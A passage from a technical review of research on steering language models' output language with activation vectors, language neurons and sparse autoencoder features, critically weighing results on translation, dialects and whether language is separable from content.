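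The prompt already named the language, so the vector reinforced an existing instruction. Averaged over the languages and both tasks, steering raised the classifiers' F1 score by 1.7 to 3.2 points, depending on the model and layer. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a class's items that the classifier finds with the share of items it assigns to that class that belong there.) When the prompt also included five examples in the target language, the gain was 1.2 to 2.7 points.

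Amharic data from Llama 3.1 8B improved most, by 8.5 to 10.6 points. Without steering, a sentiment classifier trained on this model's Amharic reviews had an F1 score of only 53.7.

These gains may be overstated. For each language, task and layer, the researchers generated data at four steering strengths and used labelled validation data to choose the best, but they seem to have generated only one unsteered dataset. Choosing the best of four unsteered datasets would make the comparison fairer. When the researchers used a single strength for all languages at a given layer, steering without examples helped in 64–73% of cases, compared with 86–91% when they chose the strength separately for each language and task. Low-resource languages may have no validation data for tuning the strength.

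The steered text was usually more varied when the prompt had no examples, but it wasn't always better written. After steering at an early layer, a Gemma model rated Llama 3.1 70B's text 10.6% lower for fluency and 8.3% lower for fit to the intended label. Classifiers trained on text steered at that layer still improved by 2.6 points on average. Classifiers may learn more from varied but flawed examples than from fluent, repetitive ones, so their improvement doesn't show that steering preserved the text's quality.

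It is also uncertain how much these vectors have to do with language. Cegin and colleagues made a second set, called quality vectors, by subtracting the mean for machine back-translations from the mean for the human originals. When the prompt had no examples, the quality vectors produced slightly larger gains on average than the first set. In the Llama models, each language's two vectors lay almost along the same line, pointing the same way for Amharic, Hebrew and Maltese and in opposite directions for the other eight languages.

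Unrelated vectors with thousands of numbers would be nearly perpendicular, so a single direction probably dominates both sets. One possible cause is the start-of-sequence marker, which in Llama models usually has a far larger activation than any other token. The fewer tokens a text has, the more the marker affects their average. If the researchers included the marker in their averages, their vectors may largely reflect how many tokens each text contains.

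### Translation

Translation is a stricter test of meaning than question answering, because the output has to preserve everything in the input. *Bridging the Language Gaps in Large Language Models with Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Intervention* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares a constant vector with INCLINE, which fits a matrix to 500 pairs of translated sentences. Both are meant to move activations towards English. The table shows BLEU scores for BLOOMZ, a 7-billion-parameter multilingual model. BLEU counts matching short phrases as well as single words, while BLEU-1 counts only single words.

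| Method | FLORES, languages in BLOOMZ's training | FLORES, other languages | WMT23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.6 | 21.1 | 13.8 |
| Constant vector | 60.6 | 16.8 | 13.7 |
| INCLINE | 61.3 | 22.0 | 14.2 |

The constant vector helped with languages the model knew but harmed translation for those it didn't. The matrix did slightly better than no steering in all three columns. This might be because it adapts to each activation. But INCLINE also changes only the last token of the prompt, while the constant vector affects many positions, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

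INCLINE's results also only weakly support the idea that its gains come from moving activations towards English. The method adds a multiple of the mapped activation to the original, and on a story-completion task the best multiple for Chinese was negative, which pushes the activation away from its English counterpart.

These tests prompted the model to translate. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction and gave models only a sentence marked as a question, followed by a space for the answer. They steered with vectors from two groups of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. One group carried the target language and the other the requirement to preserve the input's meaning.

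Gemma 3 12B translated about as well as it did with an explicit instruction when one vector set the output language and a second set the task, each applied to about 1% of the heads. The second vector matters because changing the language doesn't determine whether the model translates a sentence or replies to it. When a language vector alone produces a poor translation, the cause may be the unspecified task rather than a loss of meaning.

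### Separating lost skill from missing skill

Suppose a model answers 60% of English questions correctly, but only 35% when a vector makes it answer in Thai. The switch may have impaired the model's skill, or the model may never have been good at answering in Thai. The unsteered model's score on the same questions, asked and answered in Thai, distinguishes these explanations. If that score is also 35%, the model was already weaker in Thai, but if it is 60%, the switch lost a skill that the model has in both languages.

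Lopo and colleagues include this baseline in a small human evaluation of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with 30 samples per condition and correctness rated from 1 to 5.

| Target | English question, English answer | English question, steered answer | Question and answer in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 2.07 | 2.00 | 1.70 |
| Thai | 2.07 | 1.07 | 1.13 |

When steered into Indonesian, the model answered nearly as well as it did in English, where its ability was modest. When steered into Thai, it got almost every answer wrong, but it did hardly better when the question was in Thai, so the vector probably isn't the cause. Comparing only English with steered Thai would have suggested that the switch destroyed the skill.

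Sterz and colleagues tested both kinds of MultiQ question in five languages (English, French, German, Turkish and Chinese), so the same comparison is possible for those. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | Question in the target language, unsteered | Question in another language, unsteered | With ReCoVeR | With ReCoVeR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 64.4% | 16.1% | 30.8% | 47.5% |
| Qwen | 61.8% | 37.5% | 43.1% | 45.0% |
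| Gemma | 38.5% | 24.2% | 34.9% | 39.4% |

Llama's result with ReCoVeR is the most worrying. Its adherence for these languages was 97%, so wrong-language answers explain very little of the gap between 30.8% and 64.4%. Weakness in the target language doesn't explain the gap either, because Llama can answer well in these languages.

Some of the gap may come from reading comprehension, since the cross-language questions included some in Basque and Swahili, which Llama probably understands less well. But ReCoVeR+ scored 47.5% on the same questions. Its training didn't improve Llama's accuracy on same-language questions, so it probably didn't just make the model better at answering. This suggests that the fixed vector took away a substantial part of Llama's skill, perhaps 17 points of accuracy or more.

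Gemma seems to have kept most of its skill, but its baseline is less reliable. Without steering, it answered correctly in English on 48.8% of questions asked in other languages but only 30.0% of questions asked in English, so the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. A firmer test would have the unsteered model answer every question in the source language and a translation of it in the target language, then have the steered model switch between the two.

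## Smaller interventions: neurons, sparse features and dialects

An ordinary language vector changes nearly every number in an activation. If the output language depended on only a few parts of the model, a much smaller change could switch it, perhaps with less damage to the content. Researchers have looked for such parts among the model's neurons and the features that sparse autoencoders find.

### Finding language neurons

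Each transformer layer contains a block that expands a token's activation into a longer list of numbers, called neurons, before compressing it again. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, in proportion to the neuron's activation. Llama 2 70B has about 2.3 million neurons.

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a widely used way to find the ones associated with a language. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through a model and recorded how often each neuron was active, meaning that its activation was above zero. If pₖ is the share of language k's tokens on which a neuron is active, its score is the entropy

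LAPE = −Σ p′ₖ log p′ₖ, where p′ₖ = pₖ / Σ pⱼ

Language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is low when a neuron is active mainly for one or two languages. With four languages, a neuron active on 80% of French tokens and 5% of tokens in each other language scores 0.61. A neuron active on 80% of tokens in every language scores 1.39, the maximum.

A neuron that is active on one French token in a thousand, and never in any other language, would have zero entropy even though it does almost nothing. Tang and colleagues therefore took the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and kept only those that were often active in at least one language. For Llama 2 70B, this meant being active on more than 51.5% of that language's tokens.

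This left about 23,000 neurons for seven languages. English had 836, while each of the others had roughly 5,000 to 6,000. A neuron can count for more than one language, and Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of theirs. Most of the neurons were near the first and last layers of the model, with about 7,000 in the second layer and only about 100 in each layer from 5 to 47.

### Switching neurons off and on

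Tang and colleagues switched neurons off by setting their activations to zero. They then used GPT-4 to rate the model's answers to open questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Neurons switched off | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

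Each language was harmed most by switching off its own neurons, but switching off the Spanish neurons harmed French almost as much as switching off the French ones. At least for closely related languages, these neurons are only partly specific to one language.

The researchers switched neurons on by raising the neurons' activations to the average for the language. When questions and answers were meant to be in the same language, this increased average adherence over six languages from 70% to 96%. Quality ratings rose for every language except Vietnamese.

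Tang and colleagues give a single example of switching between languages. They asked a question in Spanish about time management, with the Spanish neurons turned off and the Chinese ones turned on. The answer was in fluent Chinese except for its first word, the English "Time". *CLaS-Bench* later tested LAPE neurons on a much larger scale, and on Llama they came second to the language vector.

### Sparse features and how specific they are

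A neuron can take part in several unrelated computations, so changing it may have side effects. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these computations. It is a small network that converts an activation h into a much longer list f, then reconstructs the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in f measures how active one feature is, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Researchers train the network to reconstruct activations accurately with few features active at once. One public set of these networks for Llama 3.1 8B maps each activation of 4,096 numbers to 32,768 features.

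"Sparse" means that only a few features are active at a time. A single feature's direction can still involve most of the numbers in the activation and the outputs of many neurons, so output language could depend on one feature and also be spread over thousands of neurons.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how specific a feature is to a language L with the difference

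ν = (mean activation on L) − (average of the mean activations on the other languages)

The experiment used 100 parallel sentences in ten languages. In most cases, one feature had a far higher ν than the rest, though some languages also had a strong second feature. English behaved differently, so it was left out of later tests.

Because ν is a difference rather than a ratio, it can be high for features that activate strongly on every language. A feature with a mean activation of 50 on French and 44 on other languages would outrank one with 5 on French and zero elsewhere. Features shared by related languages can also rank highly. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

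Deng and colleagues then ablated each language's top two features and measured how well the model predicted text. Prediction became much worse in that language and changed little in the others, although the size of the effect varied between layers. In some layers, removing both French features worsened prediction of French text by more than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. One explanation is that each feature can partly make up for the loss of the other, which would fit Punglia and colleagues' finding that a model still contains information about the language after ablation.

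### Adding the vector only where it is needed

Deng and colleagues also used these features to control an ordinary language vector:

h′ = h + (μ_target − μ_source) if the source language's top two features are active

h′ = h otherwise

The researchers didn't scale the vector to length one. The features determine only which tokens receive the vector, so this method doesn't test whether a few features are enough to switch the language.

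The rule leaves text unchanged if it isn't in the source language. In the earlier example with two numbers per token, the English-to-French vector was (−4, 0). Adding it to "chien" at (−2, 5) gives (−6, 5), far from any French word. With the rule, "chien" doesn't move because the English features are inactive. Like LiSeCo, the rule also makes it safer to intervene in several layers, because nothing is added at the next layer if the first shift has turned off the source features.

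In the main test, the models had to continue a text in a different language. The researchers applied the plain vector at one layer and the controlled version at three, because the plain vector performed worse when applied at more layers. The table averages the results over nine languages. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text in other languages while the intervention is in place.

| Model | Plain vector: adherence, loss | With the rule: adherence, loss |
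|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 88.9%, 4.9 | 88.5%, 4.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.0%, 4.3 | 88.1%, 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1%, 3.9 | 89.7%, 3.3 |

The clearest benefit is the lower loss. A drop of 0.7 roughly halves perplexity, so the rule prevents a good deal of damage to other text. Adherence improved on only two of the three models, and the test did not measure whether the continuation made sense.

*LangFIR* retested the rule at a single layer, on translation from English. The rule did about as well as the plain vector on Llama 3.1 8B but much worse on two Gemma 3 models. Using one layer removes one of the rule's main advantages. The rule also depends on good features for the source language, which was always English here, and Deng and colleagues had left English out. That can't be the whole explanation, though, since the rule worked on Llama.

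### Steering with one feature

In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner and colleagues switched the output language by adding a single feature's direction to the residual stream. They scaled the direction by the average difference in the feature's activation between the target language and the others, so the added change was about as large as the natural difference.

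They told three models to translate English sentences "into a target language" without naming it. The feature had to determine whether the output was in German, Spanish, French, Japanese or Chinese. These are averages over the models and languages:

| Method | Adherence | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction naming the language | 97% | 32.1 |
| Sparse feature | 92–93% | 11.8 |
| Language neurons | 25% | 5.9 |

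The feature did far better than the neurons and nearly matched the instruction on adherence, but its BLEU score was much lower. Zwirner and colleagues attribute the lower score to the models continuing to write after a largely correct translation. One French translation ends in a long string of "2.2.2.2".

The translations also have faults. A German one begins "Auf Montag, Wissenschaftler", which uses the wrong preposition and English word order, and a Spanish one has "El graduó" without the required "se". The meaning is clear in both, so the feature seems to have damaged grammar more than content.

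For question answering, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B an English passage and question and wanted the answer in another language. Each cell shows adherence, then accuracy among the answers in the correct language.

| Target | Instruction | Feature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 36%, 75% | 38%, 71% | 84%, 71% |
| Spanish | 29%, 62% | 80%, 55% | 95%, 67% |
| Chinese | 20%, 65% | 82%, 58% | 96%, 57% |

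The feature controlled the output language much better than the instruction did for Spanish and Chinese, but not for German. Accuracy was four to seven points lower with the feature than with the instruction. That might reflect a small loss of content, or it might be noise, since each language had only 100 questions and the instruction produced as few as 20 answers in the target language.

### Finding features from one language

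Deng's and Zwirner's methods both compare text in several languages. *LangFIR* needs only about 100 sentences in the target language. It first selects the features that are active in nearly all of these sentences, which excludes most topic features because no topic appears in every sentence. It then discards any that are also active in nearly all sequences of random tokens, since these respond to things like punctuation and formatting.

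Fewer than five features per language usually remain. The researchers add up their directions, weighted by average activation, and scale the result to length one. Without the random-token step, adherence on Llama was about 18 times lower, even after the researchers retuned the settings.

The table compares this method with the ordinary language vector, computed from 100 pairs of parallel sentences. The translation score is adherence multiplied by BLEU, averaged over 12 languages. The question-answering score is word overlap with the correct answer, averaged over five languages.

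| Model | Translation: *LangFIR*, language vector | Question answering: *LangFIR*, language vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.5, 15.3 | 16.7, 14.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.6, 23.9 | 20.0, 21.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.4, 22.2 | 21.6, 20.7 |

A handful of features therefore does about as well as the full vector on average, and a single feature was almost as good on Llama. But results vary widely between languages. In translation with Llama, *LangFIR* scored 16.1 for Polish, where the language vector scored 6.9, but only 2.7 for Dutch, where the vector scored 23.7. The method evidently depends on whether the autoencoder has a good feature for the language, or whether the selection finds it.

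### Why the rankings differ

*CLaS-Bench* found that sparse features were much worse than the ordinary vector, but it used them differently. It took the difference between the two languages' averages over all features. Converting that difference back into an activation gives

W_dec(f̄_target − f̄_source) = (mean of ĥ on the target) − (mean of ĥ on the source)

This is the ordinary language vector, but computed from the autoencoder's reconstructions. If the reconstructions were perfect, it would be identical to the ordinary one. In *LangFIR*'s translation test, the two vectors performed almost equally on Gemma 3 4B, with scores of 23.2 and 23.9. On Llama, the vector from reconstructions scored 4.7 and the ordinary one 22.2, which suggests a problem with the reconstructions or with how *LangFIR* applied the autoencoder.

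*LangFIR* and Zwirner and colleagues both got good results by selecting features from the same public set of Llama autoencoders. The set therefore contains usable language features, even though averaging over all its features makes a poor vector. The set may have failed in *Multilingual Steering by Design* for a similar reason. Zwirner and colleagues could also search every layer, not just the five available to *CLaS-Bench*.

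Results for neurons depend on how researchers select them. Zwirner and colleagues selected neurons with classifiers rather than LAPE, so their low scores do not contradict the strong results in *CLaS-Bench*. Adherence with their neurons was also much higher on Llama (45%) than on Gemma 2 2B (5%).

The wording and position of an instruction may change how prompting ranks against other methods. In *LangFIR*'s question-answering test, the instruction came before the English passage, and models mostly ignored it. Zwirner and colleagues put theirs after the question, and Llama followed it 28% of the time on average. Both groups used models without instruction training, which are likely to follow instructions less reliably than the chat models in *CLaS-Bench*.

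Small leads may also come from tuning. For Gemma, *LangFIR* tried strengths that differed by factors of ten, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000, so a method that works best at 3,000 would be at a disadvantage. Zwirner and colleagues report the best feature for each language and seem to have chosen it on the same samples they used for scoring. A lead of one or two points therefore means little, but the gap between Zwirner's features and neurons is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

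### Arabic dialects as a hard case

Arabic dialects share a script and much of their vocabulary with one another and with Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) tried to steer two Arabic models, ALLaM 7B and Fanar 9B, towards particular dialects.

They selected neurons with LAPE and multiplied those neurons' activations by 2 in ALLaM and by 4 in Fanar. They also used translated sentence pairs to compute a vector from Standard Arabic to each dialect, formatting each sentence as if the model had written it so that the vector would reflect writing in the dialect and not just reading it. They added the vector, without scaling it to length one, while the model generated its first 30 tokens.

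Human raters judged how authentic the dialect was, from 1 to 5, when the prompt was already in that dialect:

| Model and dialect | Unsteered | Neurons | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM, Egyptian | 2.86 | 3.39 | 4.32 |
| ALLaM, Moroccan | 2.44 | 3.13 | 3.78 |
| ALLaM, Saudi | 1.67 | 1.54 | 3.36 |
| Fanar, Egyptian | 1.06 | 1.32 | 3.42 |
| Fanar, Moroccan | 1.46 | 2.18 | 3.26 |
| Fanar, Saudi | 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.13 |

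The vector did better than the neurons in every row, though it had no real effect on Fanar's Saudi Arabic. For Fanar's Moroccan Arabic, it lowered the raters' scores from 3.86 to 2.18 for fluency and from 3.70 to 2.53 for coherence. An AI judge, however, rated the steered text slightly more coherent than the unsteered text. This disagreement is a reason for caution about studies that rely on AI judges to measure content preservation.

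When the prompt was in Standard Arabic, amplifying the neurons failed completely. With the vector, the AI judge rated ALLaM's authenticity at 4.1 for Egyptian and 2.6 for Saudi, and Fanar's at 2.2 and 1.1. Elozeiri and colleagues conclude that neurons can reinforce a dialect but can't induce one. The method may instead have failed because it multiplies activations. If a Standard Arabic prompt leaves a dialect neuron's activation near zero, doubling it changes almost nothing, while a vector adds the same amount whatever the starting point. Tang and colleagues' method of setting neurons to their average activation for the language would avoid this problem, so the failure may not be due to the small number of neurons.

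### How much of the dialect direction the neurons reach

Elozeiri and colleagues also calculated how much of each dialect vector the selected neurons could produce. Since each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, a group of neurons can only push in combinations of those vectors. The researchers projected the dialect vector v onto the space of these combinations:

coverage = ‖projection of v‖² / ‖v‖²

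If v is (3, 4) and the neurons can change only the first number, coverage is 9/25, or 36%. The researchers computed coverage over all layers and compared it with the coverage of the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer.

| Model and city | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM, Cairo | 20.6% | 11.5% |
| ALLaM, Rabat | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| ALLaM, Riyadh | 9.2% | 7.2% |
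| Fanar, Cairo | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| Fanar, Rabat | 10.1% | 5.6% |
| Fanar, Riyadh | 4.7% | 2.9% |

The selected neurons made up less than 1% of the neurons but covered between 5% and 21% of the dialect direction across the six cities tested. Random neurons often covered nearly as much. The selected neurons were clearly above the random level for all six cities in Fanar, but only for Cairo and Beirut in ALLaM.

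Even at the highest coverage, 20.6%, the best possible push from these neurons has a cosine similarity of only about 0.45 with the dialect vector. However, coverage includes only what neurons add directly at their own layer. The dialect vector at a late layer also contains the effects of earlier layers, so changing early neurons could have more influence than the coverage suggests.

### Script, language and content

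Switching dialects by changing neurons may be harder partly because the script stays the same. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) transliterated text from other scripts into Latin letters and looked for language neurons and sparse features again. Hindi in Latin letters shared almost none of them with either Hindi in its own script or English. Shuffling the words in each sentence had much less effect than transliteration on which neurons and features they found.

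Some script-specific neurons can also switch the output language. When Verma and colleagues set the neurons linked only to Hindi in its own script to their English averages in Llama 3.2 1B, the model wrote fluent English. Doing the same to neurons shared by both versions of Hindi had little effect. Switching a few script-specific parts could therefore change the language without much effect on meaning, but this would not show that a model keeps grammar or word choice separate from content. The success of Spanish and German features is more informative because they can't work by script alone.

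The ablation results mainly show that a model can lose some of its French while keeping its Japanese. They don't separate language from content, because a model that predicts French text less well may have lost French wording or the ability to interpret what the text is about.

Deng and colleagues' experiment with mixed-language sentences is closer to a test of separability. After Spanish text, a French noun activated the Spanish feature more strongly, and the French feature less strongly, than it did on its own. These features therefore respond to the language of the surrounding sentence as well as to the word itself. Separability would also require the model's representation of the noun's meaning to stay the same, which the experiment didn't measure.

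## What a successful switch can prove about language and content

Language and content are separable if each can be changed without changing the other. A successful switch is evidence, at most, that the language can be changed without changing the content. Papers on language vectors make claims of very different strength, and each claim needs its own experiment.

| Claim | Experiment that would establish it |
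|---|---|
| The activations reveal the language | A classifier identifies the language of new text far more often than chance |
| Adding the vector is enough to switch | Language adherence rises much more than with a random vector of the same length |
| Removing the direction stops the language | The model loses that language but keeps others, and removing a random direction has little effect |
| The switch leaves content unchanged | The steered answer agrees with the unsteered model's answer to the same question in the target language |
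| Changing content leaves language unchanged | Researchers replace a concept inside the model, and the output has the new concept in the old language |

None of these claims follows from the one above it.

### Where one claim holds and the next fails

A model can clearly encode the difference between two related languages and still be hard to switch from one to the other. Qian and Scherrer (2026) found this in *Language Defaults Before Content* using activation patching, which copies an activation from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another. They looked for sentences that Gemma 3 4B translated well in one direction and badly in another, then copied the activation at the prompt's last token from the successful run into the failing one.

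At layers 24 and 25, 50 sparse autoencoder features captured 91–95% of the average difference between prompts for Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk, or for Russian and Ukrainian. But copying the whole activation from a successful prompt into a failing one switched only 6–7% of outputs, compared with 0–3% without patching. When the successful prompt asked for English, 76% switched at the same layer, so the layer being too late can't alone explain the low rate. The failing prompt still named its own target language and gave five examples in it, and these may outweigh one altered token when the two languages are similar. The Maltese vector in *CLaS-Bench* and some of LiSeCo's accurate classifiers also failed to control the output.

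Adding a vector can switch the output language even if the model doesn't need that direction to produce the language. Srivastav's axis pushed Qwen into Chinese, but removing it from the early and middle layers did not change Chinese answers. Later layers may have restored the missing component. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which studies "derailed" answers rather than language, guards against this by removing a direction at all 80 layers of a model. Derailed answers fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. A similar test for language would probably have to remove each layer's own axis.

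Removing language directions can also change whether an answer is right. When Punglia and colleagues partly removed ten directions from Qwen, some of its maths answers were no longer in the language of the problem. Accuracy rose from 62.8% to 65.8%, while the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. This is an imperfect example because the removal was only partial, but the content clearly changed.

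The change in accuracy may come from the output language itself. Punglia and colleagues replaced the worked examples and the answer cue in the prompt with English or Chinese versions, without changing any activations. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points with English and 3.4 with Chinese, while the share of answers in the problem's language fell by 65 and 95 points, respectively. So a model could represent language and content separately in its activations and still give different answers in different languages, because each word it writes affects the next. The fourth experiment in the table therefore compares the steered answer with an unsteered answer in the target language.

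Even if a switch preserves content perfectly, it may not be possible to change the content alone at the same place. In a word-translation experiment in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) could change the language alone by patching the prompt's last token, but they couldn't change the concept alone there at any layer. They had to patch a different token to do that.

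### A switch that works although language and content interact

A constant shift can succeed even when no constant shift is correct. In the earlier example with two numbers per token, English and French used the same content numbers. Suppose instead that French spreads them out more:

| Meaning | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (2, 5) | (−2, 6) |
| House | (2, 1) | (−2, 0) |

Language and content now interact, because the number that stands for "dog" depends on the language. Getting from "dog" to "chien" takes a shift of (−4, 1), while getting from "house" to "maison" takes (−4, −1). The language vector is the difference between the two languages' means, (−4, 0), so it misses both French words. It moves "dog" to (−2, 5) instead of (−2, 6), and "house" to (−2, 1) instead of (−2, 0).

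The model may still produce the right words. When the language number is negative, a later layer might move the content number to 6 if it is above 3, and to 0 if it is below. This would correct both activations exactly, and measurements taken afterwards would show no error. Alternatively, the output step might depend only on whether the content number is above or below 3, in which case 5 and 6 would have the same effect and no correction would be needed.

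The error matters once the vocabulary contains words with closer meanings. For example, suppose the word "wolf" is at (2, 4.4) in English and (−2, 5.1) in French, and is too rare to affect the means. The shifted "dog" at (−2, 5) is then 0.1 away from "loup" (wolf) and 1 away from "chien". If the output step picks the nearest French word, it produces a fluent French sentence about the wrong animal. A test that only distinguishes dogs from houses would miss this, and so might a judge that scores relevance.

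### Many vectors can produce the same behaviour

If the output step ignores part of an activation, it also ignores part of any vector added to it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a steering vector's success therefore can't identify it as the direction the model itself uses. For a small push,

change in output scores ≈ c J v

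where v is the vector, c is the steering strength and J is a matrix that gives the effect of each number in the activation on each output score. If some other vector v₀ has no effect, so that J v₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = J v

and v + v₀ steers exactly as well as v. Any multiple of v₀ would do, so there are infinitely many equivalent vectors.

Vectors with the same effect on a model's output language can point in very different directions. Suppose the model's preference for French over English depends only on the sum of two numbers. Adding (4, 0), (1, 3) or (0, 4) to those numbers then has the same effect, although (4, 0) and (0, 4) are perpendicular.

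The argument depends on how much of the activation has no effect on the output, which is hard to measure. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on the output for one prompt may have an effect for another. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the part with no effect from the activations for 200 prompts, which varied noticeably along only 57 to 63 directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space. But 200 activations can't vary along more than 199 directions, so this method would count most of the space as having no effect in any model of that size. A direction along which activations rarely vary could also have a large effect on the output, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not verify the link between variation and effect.

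They tested the argument on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. None of these is language. For each trait, they averaged the activation differences over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and added the result at a middle layer. They then added a random vector perpendicular to the steering vector as well, and used classifiers to check whether the trait changed. The average effect size was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, where values below 0.2 count as negligible. (An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores.)

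The researchers also compared the usual vector with the main direction of variation in the same activations. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects on the traits differed little. For sentiment in Llama, the similarity was −0.54 and the effect size was 0.19. That could mean that many directions control sentiment. It could also mean that neither vector changed sentiment much, since the researchers could equally have used the opposite of the main direction.

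Adding a random vector as long as the steering vector changed the next-token scores by 54% to 105% as much as steering had, so these vectors did affect the output. The experiment therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the mathematics does, namely that quite different changes to an activation can receive about the same trait score. This is still reason to doubt that a good score identifies a unique direction.

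Venkatesh and Kurapath describe the limitation as "representational, not functional" and don't conclude that steering is ineffective. If a language vector switches the output language and random vectors of the same length don't, something in the vector influences the language. In the example with the sum, (4, 0) and (0, 4) both cause the model to write French, but the result doesn't show which of them the model normally uses.

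Comparing a vector with natural activations can help show whether it switches the language in a way the model ordinarily does. Suppose the activations for English and French text differ by (4, 0), but adding (0, 4) also makes the model write French. The second vector then works through a change that doesn't ordinarily distinguish the two languages. A vector computed from the mean activations for each language has an advantage over one chosen only for its effect, because it describes a difference that already occurs in the model. It may still include components that the later layers ignore.

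Some evidence suggests that different vectors can have the same effect on output language. Qian and Scherrer switched Gemma's output to English in four ways at layer 16. In three, they replaced the last token's activation with one from the same sentence, one from a different sentence, or an average. In the fourth, they added the difference between means without scaling it to length one. All four raised the overlap with an English reference translation to a similar level. This is weaker evidence than finding unrelated directions that work equally well, because all four presumably share a component that signals English.

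*Perturbation Probing* (2026) made a vector by subtracting the entry for English in the model's output vocabulary from the entry for Chinese. Adding it to Qwen3-4B at layer 18 or 19 produced a correct answer about the capital of France in fluent Chinese. The same method failed at every layer of Gemma-3-4B, and the paper concludes that whether language is linear depends on the architecture. But Qian and Scherrer switched the base version of Gemma-3-4B to English by adding a difference between means. The comparison isn't exact, because the target languages and prompts differed, but the failure of one vector doesn't show that all others would fail.

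### When languages are separable from one another

Perpendicular directions are often taken as a sign of separability, but whether two vectors are perpendicular depends on how one measures angles. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, a paper from a workshop at the ICML conference, use a measure designed to fit a causal definition. Two concepts are causally separable if intervening on one doesn't affect the distribution of the other. In the theory they adopt, the directions of such concepts are perpendicular under the product

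⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

Here Σ describes how the model's output vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary, vary and correlate. Dividing by this variation gives less weight to directions in which the vectors vary a lot. Suppose the first number in an output vector has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The ordinary product of (2, 1) and (2, −1) is 4 − 1 = 3, so they overlap, but the adjusted product is 4/4 − 1/1 = 0, so they count as separable.

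Marinov and colleagues studied English, German, Dutch, Swedish, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each of the 28 language pairs, they averaged the differences between the output vectors of words and their translations, using only single-token words, and scaled the average to length one under the adjusted product.

The directions for most pairs with no language in common, such as English–French and German–Spanish, were nearly perpendicular. Directions for pairs that share a language, such as English–French and English–German, overlap because of that shared language. Some directions between related languages also overlapped, despite having no language in common. For example, the Italian–Portuguese direction also partly separated French text from Spanish text. Directions for pairs that include German overlapped with a direction for capital letters,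 probably because German capitalises its nouns.

The languages within a family also had a regular arrangement. The four Germanic languages lay roughly at the corners of a tetrahedron perpendicular to a direction for the whole family. Marinov and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy in which the model represents the family approximately independently of the particular language.

Languages are a difficult case for this theory because it assumes that researchers can change one concept and hold the rest fixed. A word pair such as "king" and "queen" nearly meets this assumption, but a translation pair usually changes spelling, grammatical gender and frequency along with the language. Related languages also share words and word pieces, so making Spanish more likely can make some Portuguese tokens more likely too. And because a text is usually in one language, a model that becomes more likely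 to write in French must become less likely to write in some other language.

Marinov and colleagues put more weight on the exceptions because near-perpendicular angles are common in spaces with many dimensions. The pattern of exceptions is good evidence that the model reflects relationships between languages. It is much weaker evidence on whether language is separable from content, because the study mainly compares languages with each other. The study also examines the vocabulary's output vectors, while most language vectors act on earlier layers.

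Adding the directions to the model's activations shifted the odds between pairs of translated words as expected, but gave only limited control over generated text. So directions can look separable by their angles and still work poorly for switching the output language.

### Swapping the language and the concept between prompts

Dumas and colleagues tested language against content directly. They gave Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, prompts with five example translations of single words followed by a word to translate. One prompt might ask for the German word for "book" in Italian, and another for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They then copied the last token's activation from the first prompt into the second, at one layer at a time. This was the typical output over 200 pairs of prompts:

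| Layer | Output of the patched run | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | The Chinese word for "lemon" | Nothing |
| 12–16 | "Limone", Italian for "lemon" | The language |
| 17–31 | "Libro", Italian for "book" | The language and the concept |

In the middle range, the copied activation already specifies Italian but not yet the concept of a book. The later layers get the concept of a lemon from the rest of the prompt.

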